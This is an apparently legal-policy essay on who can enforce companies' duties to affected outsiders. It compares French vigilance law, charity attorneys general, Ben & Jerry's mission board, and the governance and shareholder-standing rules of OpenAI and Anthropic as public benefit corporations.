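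The court ordered the company to add these emissions to its risk map, along with measures to deal with them. The associations had also asked it to order production cuts of 37% for oil and 25% for gas by 2030, and a stop to new fields. The judges refused, and also declined to set a target. The company has six months to comply, and the court will look at the new plan in early 2027. A lawyer for Notre Affaire à Tous, one of the associations, argues that the duty to include measures will force the company to reduce its emissions. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) reports that TotalEnergies has appealed.

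### What the French law would do for the street

Suppose the delivery company were French and employed 6,000 people. The residents could send a notice arguing that night lorries threaten their health and that the company's risk map leaves this out. If the company ignored them for three months, they could go to court. They would first have to show that the harm was serious.

If the affected people succeeded, the court would order the company to add the noise to its risk map and adopt suitable measures. The company would choose the measures, such as a lower speed limit, quieter vehicles or the bypass, and the judges would check whether they fitted the risk. Once the company had written that lorries wake two hundred people every night, a plan to give drivers a leaflet on considerate driving would look inadequate for the risk it had described. The court can judge whether the company is doing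 anything serious about a risk it has admitted, but not whether £300 is a good enough reason to wake two hundred people.

The residents would also know more than they do under section 172 or Delaware's statute. The La Poste judges held that a published map must let the public see precisely which risks the business creates. But the map need not include the £300, because companies may keep their commercial strategy confidential. A resident who became ill could claim damages if she proved that a proper plan would have prevented her illness.

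### Losing the title of *société à mission*

France also has something closer to a benefit corporation. Since 2019, a company can call itself a *société à mission*, or mission-driven company, if its articles state a purpose and a set of social and environmental objectives. A separate committee that includes at least one employee monitors the mission, and an independent body checks whether the company is meeting its objectives. Danone became one in 2020.

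If the company breaks the conditions, or the independent body concludes that it has missed an objective, the public prosecutor or any interested person may ask a judge to make it stop using the title. Patagonia's customer service staff, who had no standing in California, could probably have counted as interested persons if their employer had been a French company with a similar promise. But they would have needed the independent body to find that the company had broken its promise, and they could have won only an order that the company stop using the title, so they would still have had to move or resign.

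The title is worth most to companies that sell to the public, so the threat to remove it resembles the pressure on Nike's brand that Grant and Keohane described. The judge also doesn't need a standard of her own, because she relies on the company's own objectives and someone else's verdict on them. But the vigilance law gives affected people a better chance of changing what a company does or of being compensated for harm.

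### The European Union's change of mind

In 2024, the EU adopted a corporate sustainability due diligence directive that would have extended the French idea to every member state. Large companies would have to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own business and their partners', and try to prevent or end it. Article 29 required member states to make companies liable to people they injured by intentionally or negligently failing to do this. Member states also had to let victims authorise a union or campaign group to sue for them, and apply these rules even if the injury happened in a country with weaker ones.

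A package of amendments known as the Omnibus removed most of this. The European Commission proposed it in February 2025, and it became law in early 2026. It removed the common liability rule and countries' duties to allow claims by unions and campaign groups and to override foreign law. A country whose own law makes a company liable must still ensure full compensation. The directive now covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and its duties begin in 2029.

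Supporters of the change argued that it would spare companies cost and legal uncertainty. Whether someone can sue will now depend mostly on the country where she brings the claim. The Turkish workers could still win in Paris, because the court based its decision on what the French parliament intended and cited the directive only as support. Workers with the same complaint against a parent company in another country may have to rely on the law of the place where they were hurt. France must still adapt its 2017 law to the directive, and its government could narrow the law in the process.

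### Did everyone sue?

Few claims have been brought under the French law, although opponents of wide standing fear that it leads to many. Seven years after parliament passed the law, Morgan Lewis' *The First French Court Rulings on the Duty of Vigilance* (2024) identified only one claim that a court had held admissible, the union's case against La Poste. Others failed because the claimants had not given proper notice. More cases have gone forward since, and campaigners have targeted the bank BNP Paribas and the retailer Casino, but the number remains small for a law that covers many of the largest companies in France.

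The number is low partly because of the filters: the size threshold, the notice, the three-month wait, and the need to show an interest. The rewards are also small. SUD PTT spent almost five years on its case, from the first notice to the appeal ruling, and received €10,000 towards its costs and no damages. An individual driver would have had no reason to bring such a case.

Unions and campaign groups have brought the leading cases, and even the Turkish workers sued alongside three organisations. These groups can afford to lose money on a cause. The English court treated ClientEarth's cause as a reason to doubt its good faith, whereas the Paris court listed each association's stated aims when it introduced the claimants against TotalEnergies. The people affected therefore depend on what the groups choose to pursue, and the groups may give a noisy street much lower priority than the climate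 or the right to join a union.

| What a claimant needs | Canada's oppression remedy | French vigilance law | *Société à mission* | EU directive after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Mostly what the lawsuit brings out | Published plan and yearly account of it | Independent body's published opinion | Company's yearly statement |
| Right to complain | Security holders, directors and officers; others if the judge agrees | Anyone with a sufficient interest | Any interested person, or the prosecutor | Depends on national law |
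| Body that decides | Ordinary courts | One court in Paris | A judge | National courts and regulators |
| Standard | Reasonable expectations | A complete plan with measures that fit the risks | The company's own objectives | Depends on national law |
| Remedy | Any order the judge thinks fit | Order to complete the plan; damages for avoidable harm | Loss of the title | Full compensation, if national law makes the company liable |

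A Canadian judge can examine whether a company treated somebody fairly and undo what it did, but only for a short list of people. A French judge will hear claims from a much wider group but won't make the company's decisions for it. This limit has so far kept French judges from running companies, which opponents had feared, but it has also kept claimants from getting what they mainly wanted. The La Poste workers did not get a rule on illegal subcontracting, and the associations did not get a cut in oil production.

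Opponents can still point to the TotalEnergies case, in which a few associations kept a company in court over its main business for more than six years. If the appeal court or the 2027 review goes further into the content of the measures, their fear will look more reasonable. The law also covers only very large companies with legal departments, so we can learn little from it about what would happen if neighbours could sue any haulier with forty lorries.

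The claims uncovered breaches. La Poste, the Yves Rocher group and TotalEnergies had all published plans, and the court found all of them incomplete. Claimants choose their strongest cases, so most other companies may be doing better. But these three had published faulty plans for years before a court examined them, which makes the absence of suits against benefit corporations weaker evidence that those corporations comply.

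## Can a public official or an appointed guardian enforce the duty for them?

The Turkish workers won damages in Paris with a union and two campaign groups suing beside them. Sometimes another person or body acts entirely in the affected people's place. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein (2007), in *Accountability in an unequal world*, called this surrogate accountability. If accountability depends on sanctions, as Grant and Keohane also thought, people with little power cannot hold powerful people accountable, because they cannot punish them. Rubenstein did not expect inequality to disappear soon, so she looked for a second-best arrangement that would work between unequal parties and keep as many of the benefits of ordinary accountability as possible. She proposed a surrogate, who sets the standard, gathers the information or imposes the sanction on behalf of people who cannot.

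Rubenstein thought that having someone else enforce the duty would provide only some of the usual benefits and would normally be worse than letting people act for themselves. Suppose an official takes up the complaint about the night lorries. The residents did not choose him, and they cannot dismiss him if he settles for a lower speed limit when they wanted the bypass. He may be seeking re-election or may not want to offend a large local employer. A surrogate therefore needs both power over the company and a reason to use it as the residents would.

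### Charities and the attorney general

The state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, is the oldest surrogate of this kind in American law and enforces the duties of people who run charities. Hacker (2016) explains in *"Profit, People, Planet" Perverted* that attorneys general can sue the directors and trustees of non-profits, much as shareholders can sue company directors.

A charity's beneficiaries usually cannot sue, partly because nobody can say exactly who they are. A fund for a city's homeless people, for example, has no list of beneficiaries, and if everyone it turned away could sue, it would spend money meant for the homeless on legal fees. The attorney general can instead demand documents, ask a court to remove trustees and recover misspent money, without having suffered any injury.

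Few people do this work. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), a survey of state charity offices by Cindy Lott, Elizabeth Boris and colleagues, counted about 355 full-time posts nationwide, and nearly a third of the jurisdictions that answered had less than one full-time post. The United States has well over a million charities, so each post covers roughly three thousand. An office that size can pursue fraud and approve the occasional merger, but it cannot check how each board treats the people its charity serves.

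Most attorneys general are also elected politicians. In 2002, the trustees of a fund for a school for needy children planned to sell its controlling stake in Hershey, the chocolate company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained an injunction on the ground that a sale would hurt the town, and the trustees dropped the plan. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate that the intervention cost the trust roughly $850 million. The attorney general had protected Hershey's workers and neighbours, who could vote for him, at the expense of the children whose trust he was supposed to enforce.

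### When beneficiaries can sue a charity themselves

Courts make an exception for people with a special interest in a charity, beyond the interest that any member of the public has. Mary Grace Blasko, Curt Crossley and David Lloyd reviewed the cases in *Standing to Sue in the Charitable Sector* (1993) and found that judges tended to consider:

- how extraordinary the charity's act was, and how drastic the remedy would be;
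- whether there were signs of fraud or misconduct;
- whether the attorney general was able and willing to act;
- how clearly defined the group of beneficiaries was, and how close its relationship with the charity;
- the particular circumstances of the case.

In *Alco Gravure v. Knapp Foundation* (1985), New York's highest court let employees sue a foundation that existed for the benefit of workers at their company. Its directors planned to dissolve it and give the money to another foundation. The employees were a small, identifiable group and stood to lose everything the foundation could give them. An employee who only objected to the foundation's choice of grant recipients would probably not have been allowed to sue.

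Under the exception, the attorney general's failure to act on a beneficiary's behalf counts in favour of letting the beneficiary sue. Benefit corporation statutes have no similar rule for when shareholders fail to sue. If they did, the street's residents would qualify as a clearly defined group, but their case would be weaker because choosing a lorry route is hardly an extraordinary act.

### The Regulator of Community Interest Companies

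The United Kingdom has a specialist regulator to enforce the duty in community interest companies (CICs). A CIC is a limited company that has committed itself to benefiting a community. It accepts a cap on dividends and an "asset lock", which prevents its owners from taking its property for themselves. A 2004 Act created both the CIC and the Regulator, whom a government minister appoints.

On paper, the Regulator has more power than any plaintiff described so far. It can investigate a CIC, order an audit, sue in the company's name, appoint or remove directors, bring in a manager and ask a court to wind the company up. Anyone can complain to it for free. Every CIC must also file a yearly report for the public register on what it has done for its community.

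The Act requires the Regulator to use its supervisory powers only as far as needed to maintain confidence in CICs. The Regulator may remove a director only after finding a problem such as misconduct, mismanagement, property at risk or activity outside the company's community purpose. The test for that purpose is loose, because a company passes if a reasonable person might consider that its activities benefit the community. If the delivery company were a CIC that carried food to rural shops, it would pass no matter how many lorries it sent down the street at night.

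The Regulator has a small office and oversees more than 25,000 companies. It usually deals with complaints by writing to the directors, and it has rarely used its formal powers. The more likely causes are its instruction to regulate with a light touch, the size of its office, and the fact that CICs are usually small and have little profit to fight over. The cost of a lawsuit cannot explain the Regulator's restraint, though it might explain why duties are rarely enforced against benefit corporations.

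### Should attorneys general police benefit corporations?

Benefit corporations pay ordinary taxes and are not charities, so Hacker thinks it unlikely that attorneys general currently have any power over their internal affairs. He proposes amending the statutes to let them oversee whether a company creates the public benefit it promised, a proposal modeled partly on the CIC Regulator. His main concern is sham benefit corporations that charge conscientious customers a premium. Burba's version would cover only particularly egregious cases.

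The proposal would work best for the annual report, which Murray found few companies publish. One official with a list of companies and a standard letter could probably raise that number in a month. To challenge a decision about balancing, an attorney general would have to meet the same vague standard as a shareholder, with far less inside information. An office that may have one lawyer for all the state's charities would also have to oversee thousands of companies.

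Attorneys general already have some hold over one very large benefit corporation, OpenAI, because it began as a charity.

### The guardians at Ben & Jerry's

A company can also appoint a surrogate by contract. When Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave a board in place to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, gives the fullest account of what followed. Much of the paper relies on the two sides' court filings, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

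Nine of the board's eleven seats went to independent directors, who chose their own successors. Only a majority of these directors could request the removal of one of them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff reported, so the directors could block some decisions but could not give orders to employees.

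For twenty years both sides kept their disagreements private. In 2008, according to the board, the chief executive wanted to close the factory in Waterbury, Vermont, which would have devastated the local economy. The board objected that closing it was inconsistent with the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. The workers and the town had no claim of their own. If the board's account is right, the board, acting as their surrogate, got them more than any of the courts in the earlier examples would have.

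The arrangement broke down over Israel. Avi Zinger had made Ben & Jerry's under licence since the 1980s and sold it in Israel and the occupied territories. In July 2021, the board decided to end sales in the territories, and the company announced that it would not renew his licence. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so ending sales in the territories probably meant ending them in Israel too. At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled with him by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories.

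### Two lawsuits and the right to sue

The board sued Unilever in July 2022, arguing that the transfer broke the merger agreement. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction because the board had not shown irreparable harm, and the parties settled that December. Unilever promised to buy Palestinian almonds and to make two payments of $2.5 million to human rights organisations, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever then rejected Mittal's first choice of organisations, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

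In November 2024, the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked the donations, withheld the almond money and suppressed statements about Gaza. It later added allegations about posts criticising Donald Trump and the removal of Ben & Jerry's chief executive. Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that Unilever denied any censorship and said that the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

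While the case was pending, the owner changed the board. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Ben & Jerry's new parent added a nine-year term limit to the bylaws and counted past service toward it, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees.

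On 21 August 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven claims and part of an eighth, covering Ben & Jerry's political activism, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The merger agreement gave the board authority over the company's mission, but he found that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include suing on the company's behalf. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, could not sue for the company either. It had joined the case after Magnum stopped funding it, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

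The former directors can still pursue money due under the 2022 settlement and challenge the new eligibility rules that affect their own seats. They cannot litigate whether the owner silenced the company, because the right to bring that claim belonged to Ben & Jerry's, which the defendant owns. The founders negotiated detailed powers for the board in 2000, but under this ruling those did not include the power to enforce them.

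Days later the company announced three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their experience in civil rights, environmental and social justice, economic equity and free speech. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that the company also indicated it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen says Magnum added the directors improperly, while a company spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement.

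Ben & Jerry's still campaigns. Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026) quotes a spokesperson listing recent stands on immigration enforcement, voting rights and mail-in ballots, and a flavour launched with the slogan "Fudge Fascism". Cohen, a co-founder, thinks the brand has been far too quiet about the Trump administration. In October 2026, Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération* reported that he and his co-founder, Jerry Greenfield, were exploring a deal to transfer the company to an employee ownership plan. Magnum replied that it was not for sale, and Cohen said all he could do was increase the public pressure.

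### "Ben & Jerry's risk"

Fried and Reiter call people in the board's position "self-appointed mission guardians" and "agents without principals", because they answer to nobody. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, since investors, founders and staff with shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can't tie a guardian's pay to how much good she does, as it can tie a manager's pay to its share price, so nothing corrects her if she misjudges what the mission needs.

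The worst outcome, which they call "Ben & Jerry's risk", is that guardians harm the investors and also defeat their own purpose. In the Ben & Jerry's case, Unilever suffered boycotts, lawsuits and divestment, and Zinger, whose licence was about to expire, gained permanent rights. Their other example is OpenAI's board. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, partly over safety, but took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

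They recommend a "kill switch", which lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's stockholders can. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that guardians who know they can lose their position will back down before they go too far. He acknowledged that nobody has yet tested the kill switch.

Fried and Reiter's evidence on the harm to investors is weaker than their summary suggests. They write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but they also note that the company published disappointing results then, and a news report they cite linked the fall to commodity prices. Another report they cite links the chief executive's departure to a failed takeover and the arrival of an activist investor. The divestments and lawsuits, however, clearly followed from the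 board's decision.

The argument that the guardians defeated their own mission is open to question, because the episode may instead show that they had too little power. Unilever, not the board, gave Zinger permanent rights, and the board said that the contract forbade this. Guardians who could have enforced the contract might have stopped the transfer. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 article in the Washington University Law Review, had already argued that a parent company with different motives can mistreat a subsidiary with a social purpose, and that nobody is in a position to check it.

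Fried told Gioino that the directors "couldn't easily be removed". That was true in 2021, but in 2025 a change to the bylaws removed three of them. Fried and Reiter respond in a footnote that the legality of the removal is disputed, and that for more than four years everyone had acted as though the directors were secure. Castel's ruling came three months after their paper and makes the guardians look even weaker.

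It is also unclear whether the board went beyond its mission, as Fried and Reiter claim. They describe the historical mission as covering matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to certain farming practices, and point out that the company's articles call it "nonpartisan". But the same articles mention eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities", which could well include the West Bank.

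Whatever its cause, the conflict shows the problem Rubenstein identified. Neither the people of the West Bank nor Waterbury's factory workers had chosen the directors. Mittal also ran the Oakland Institute, a non-profit that worked on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and received support from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation while she was a trustee. She may have judged the mission correctly, but if she had not, the people she spoke for had no way to tell her.

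A kill switch does nothing about that, because it makes the guardian answer to investors. Fried and Reiter accept that it also reduces what guardians can achieve. They add that guardians at one or two companies may do society little good anyway, since competitors will take the profitable business those companies refuse.

### The three surrogates compared

| | Attorney general (charities) | CIC Regulator | Ben & Jerry's board |
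|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Independent of the charity, but usually an elected politician | Independent of the company; a minister appoints the Regulator | Chose its own members until the owner changed the rules |
| Budget | Public money, with very few staff in many states | Public money and a small office | Depended on the owner, which controlled the company's money |
| Information | Can demand documents, but must first suspect something | Yearly reports, complaints, investigations and audits | Inside knowledge, though the staff answered to the owner's chief executive |
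| Legal power | Can sue in the public interest | Can sue for the company and replace its directors | Could veto some uses of the brand, but not sue for the company |
| Who can remove them | Voters, in most states | The minister | At first only fellow directors; then the owner, through a disputed bylaw |

The Ben & Jerry's board was closest to the decisions and probably knew the most about them. It heard about the Waterbury closure in time to object, whereas an attorney general would more likely have learned of it from the news. However, the board's legal power and funding depended on the company it was supposed to restrain. Public officials can't be dismissed or have their budgets cut by a company, but they seldom know what a company is about to do.

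Neither official would be much help with the night lorries. The delivery company is not a charity or a CIC, and even under Hacker's proposal an attorney general would be unlikely to spend staff time on one street. A guardian inside the company, with a veto over night routes, could have raised the £300 before the directors chose the street. After the Ben & Jerry's ruling, a lawyer drafting her appointment would give her an express right to sue in her own name and funding that the directors could not cut off. The lawyer would also have to decide who could dismiss her. If the shareholders could, she would have to be careful about costing them £110,000 a year. If the residents could, she would have a strong reason to get the lorries off their street and little reason to consider the people who live beside the bypass.

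## Who can enforce the public-benefit commitments of OpenAI and Anthropic?

The other two companies where Fried and Reiter found mission guardians are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are now Delaware public benefit corporations. OpenAI's stated public benefit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, gives its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Both companies are meant to benefit everyone, but under section 365(b) their directors don't owe anyone a duty simply because that person is an intended beneficiary.

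Suppose one of the companies develops a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The directors read a report on how criminals might misuse it, discuss the report for an hour and approve the release. Months later, a gang uses the model to lock a hospital's records, and a patient waits six weeks longer for an operation. She believes the directors put revenue ahead of the safety of people like her. Apart from any claim over her own injury, she wants somebody to hold them to the balancing duty.

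### How OpenAI's charity kept control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. It created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors, and in December 2024 it announced a plan for the charity to give up control of the business. Campaign groups, academics and former employees wrote to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, asking them to intervene. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control.

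OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the charity became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the company's shares, then worth around $130 billion, and a warrant for more if the company's value rises far enough. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Only the foundation may appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

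The two attorneys general had power over the deal because the law requires a charity's assets to stay devoted to its purpose, and OpenAI's charity controlled the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set out her conditions in a statement of no objection. California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main terms were these:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests.
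- A safety and security committee belongs to the foundation, and can order the company to hold back a model even if the model has passed the company's own risk tests.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and see what its directors see.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
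- The company must warn the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The first term is stricter than section 365, which tells directors to balance three interests. When OpenAI's directors decide whether a model is safe enough to release, they must ignore one of the three, the stockholders' financial interests. If the minutes showed that they had released the hacking model because a competitor was about to take their customers, they would have broken this term, although they might well have satisfied the ordinary duty to balance.

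The patient cannot enforce it, because she is not a party to either document. Bonta can, since California signed the memorandum. Jennings relied on OpenAI's commitments when she decided not to object, and if OpenAI abandoned them, she could probably use her general powers over the charity. Both can demand documents from the foundation, so they are much more likely than a shareholder to find out what the directors discussed.

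However, these are the same elected officials with small charity offices, and they have to consider their voters. When Bonta announced the agreement, he listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the achievements, though it benefits Californian workers and taxpayers more than humanity as a whole. Pennsylvania's attorney general also gave weight to local interests when he stopped the sale of Hershey.

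The terms can also change. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. The public would have no vote on that, but people could write to both attorneys general again, as they did in 2025, when their letters may have helped persuade OpenAI to keep the charity in charge.

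The foundation is closest to the decisions and can stop a release before anyone is hurt, whereas a court or an attorney general would normally act only afterwards. But when the new structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The term requiring two separate directors only partly solves this problem.

### *Musk v. Altman*

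One outsider, Elon Musk, did get the restructuring before a court. He co-founded OpenAI and gave the charity about $38 million before he fell out with its other leaders. He sued in a federal court in California in August 2024, after dropping a similar case in a state court. He mainly claimed that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, had broken a charitable trust by turning the charity's work into a business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

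In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, but offered an early trial. She considered it uncertain whether Musk's gifts had created a trust.

The attorney general normally enforces charitable trusts in California, but Bonta had declined to join Musk's case. OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing to sue as a donor, partly because much of his money had reached the charity through intermediaries such as donor-advised funds, which hold donors' money and pass it on to charities the donors suggest. In January 2026, the judge rejected that argument and let the main claims go to trial. The patient could not have got that far, because she gave OpenAI no money, and a court would be very unlikely to let every member of the humanity it promised to benefit sue.

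On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. A judge may use an advisory jury on claims that she will decide herself, and its findings do not bind her. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, which ended the case in her court.

The verdict did not settle the main questions of whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust, whether its leaders had broken one, or whether Musk deserved a remedy. An appeal court would have to overturn the finding on timing before it could send those questions back to be decided. The verdict does not stop either attorney general from raising them, since neither was a party to the case.

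Musk was also an awkward representative for the public. He owned xAI, a competing AI developer, and in February 2025 he had led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI's assets. Grant and Keohane's question about who is entitled to hold the powerful accountable applies to him too. He had a grievance as a donor, but the case might never have reached trial if he had not also had a rival's motive and a lot of money for lawyers.

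The time limit is also a problem for more deserving plaintiffs, because a donor who waits to see whether a restructured charity keeps its promises may run out of time to sue. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm five years before Musk sued.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had to approve its structure. Its equivalent of OpenAI's foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023. Under the prospectus, the trustees must have no financial interest in the company and must be experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that there are meant to be five trustees. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, as Ben & Jerry's independent directors once did.

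The trust owns a single Class T share, which pays no dividends but lets the trust elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors they elect could. Anthropic's trustees are in a much stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board was, because they can replace a majority of the company's directors without going to court. The Ben & Jerry's board had to ask a court to let it sue its own parent company.

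The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that trust-appointed directors first became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Jay Kreps, another trust-appointed director, resigned the next month, and his seat was still vacant on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties.

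Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees have ever used their power to change a decision that Anthropic's executives wanted. The same charter required the company to notify the trustees before some decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The trustees could then press the directors to stop the transfer, and could remove those who refused.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, and it mentioned no one else. In an ordinary private trust, a beneficiary can sue a trustee who neglects her interests. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim, and members of the public have no such right even though the trust is meant to serve humanity.

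The agreement also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details and had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The stockholders' power to change the trust is the kill switch that Fried and Reiter recommend to protect investors. For the patient, it means that stockholders, who have the most to gain from releasing the hacking model, can overrule the trustees who might have stopped it.

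### The founders' share

The prospectus that Anthropic made public on 26 October 2026 added a second layer of control. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared Anthropic's seven drafts and found no founder share in the first. A later draft introduced one Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders formed. The share always carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. It has no economic rights and no expiry date.

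Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. If they cannot agree, it is voted in the same proportions as everyone else's shares. Financial Express lists the founders' holdings as of September, which come to about 1.7 billion shares including some options, or roughly 13% of the company after the listing. Four founders who agree could therefore control just over half the votes while owning about 7% of the shares.

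In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on certain matters, presumably including changes to the trust. If he is right, the power to overrule the trust has largely moved from outside investors to people who work at Anthropic.

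This might make the trust safer in practice. Employees who joined because of the company's mission may be more reluctant than a pension fund to abolish the trust. But they are also paid partly in shares, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when its board dismissed Altman.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's structure could make it harder for stockholders to vote out directors, and that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. NDTV Profit reports that the prospectus also warns that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, even if this hurts stockholders in the near term.

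| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | The foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects four of seven; the founders' share decides most votes on the other three |
| Who may sue over the balancing duty? | Stockholders with 2% of the shares; the attorneys general can act on their own terms | Stockholders with $2 million of shares |
| Who may inspect records? | Stockholders with a proper purpose; the chair of the foundation's safety committee; the attorneys general, for the charity | Stockholders with a proper purpose |
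| Who may change the rules? | The board and stockholders, with notice to the attorneys general; California must agree to change its memorandum | The board and stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority; founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust |
| What may the public do? | Complain to an attorney general | Buy shares, or write to the trustees |

### From $30 billion to $2 million

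Anthropic's Class A shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic had sold them at $83, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the first trade was at $111.50. The listing made it much cheaper to meet section 367's ownership test.

Before Anthropic's listing, plaintiffs needed 2% of the outstanding shares. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported a pre-listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of which is $30 billion. But that valuation includes shares that employees may receive later, which the statute doesn't count. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, making 2% worth $22 billion. Amazon and Google, whose stakes are each worth more than $100 billion, could have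 met either threshold. Nearly everyone else would have had to join with other shareholders. At the offer price, even Dario Amodei, the chief executive, falls slightly short of 2%.

Now that the shares are listed, $2 million worth is enough, which is 24,097 shares at $83 each or 17,938 at $111.50. Listing cut the requirement by a factor of 11,000.

| Company and valuation | 2% of the shares | Stake needed to sue |
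|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unlisted, about $500 billion in October 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Anthropic, unlisted, at the expected $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Anthropic, unlisted, counting only outstanding shares at $83 | $22 billion | $22 billion |
| Anthropic, listed | $22 billion or more | $2 million |

Pension funds, wealthy individuals and some charities can afford $2 million, so for the first time someone other than a business partner or an early investor could ask a court whether Anthropic's directors had balanced the three interests.

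The patient probably doesn't have $2 million. An investor who took up her cause would still have to sue as a stockholder, on the company's behalf or the investor's own. In a derivative suit, the investor would have to have owned shares when the directors approved the release, so someone who bought on the first day of trading could challenge only what Anthropic's board did from then on. *Drakes Landing* would also be an obstacle. The directors read a report and discussed it for an hour, so they were almost certainly informed, and a release that earns billions is not a waste of the company's assets.

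The investor has even less to gain than the 2% owner of the delivery company. Her $2 million stake is about 1/550,000 of Anthropic, so if her suit somehow won the company $1 billion, her share would be about $1,800. If the suit made the directors hold back a profitable model, the value of her shares would probably fall. To have a reason to sue, she would have to care about hospital patients for their own sake.

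Stockholders who want less caution have a more obvious reason to sue. If the board holds the hacking model back for six months and a competitor takes the market, anyone with $2 million of shares can allege that the directors gave the stockholders' financial interests too little weight. They would face the same safe harbour and probably lose, and protecting directors from such suits is much of the reason for being a PBC. But both kinds of plaintiff can use the easier test, and those who lost money are likely to be more numerous and better funded.

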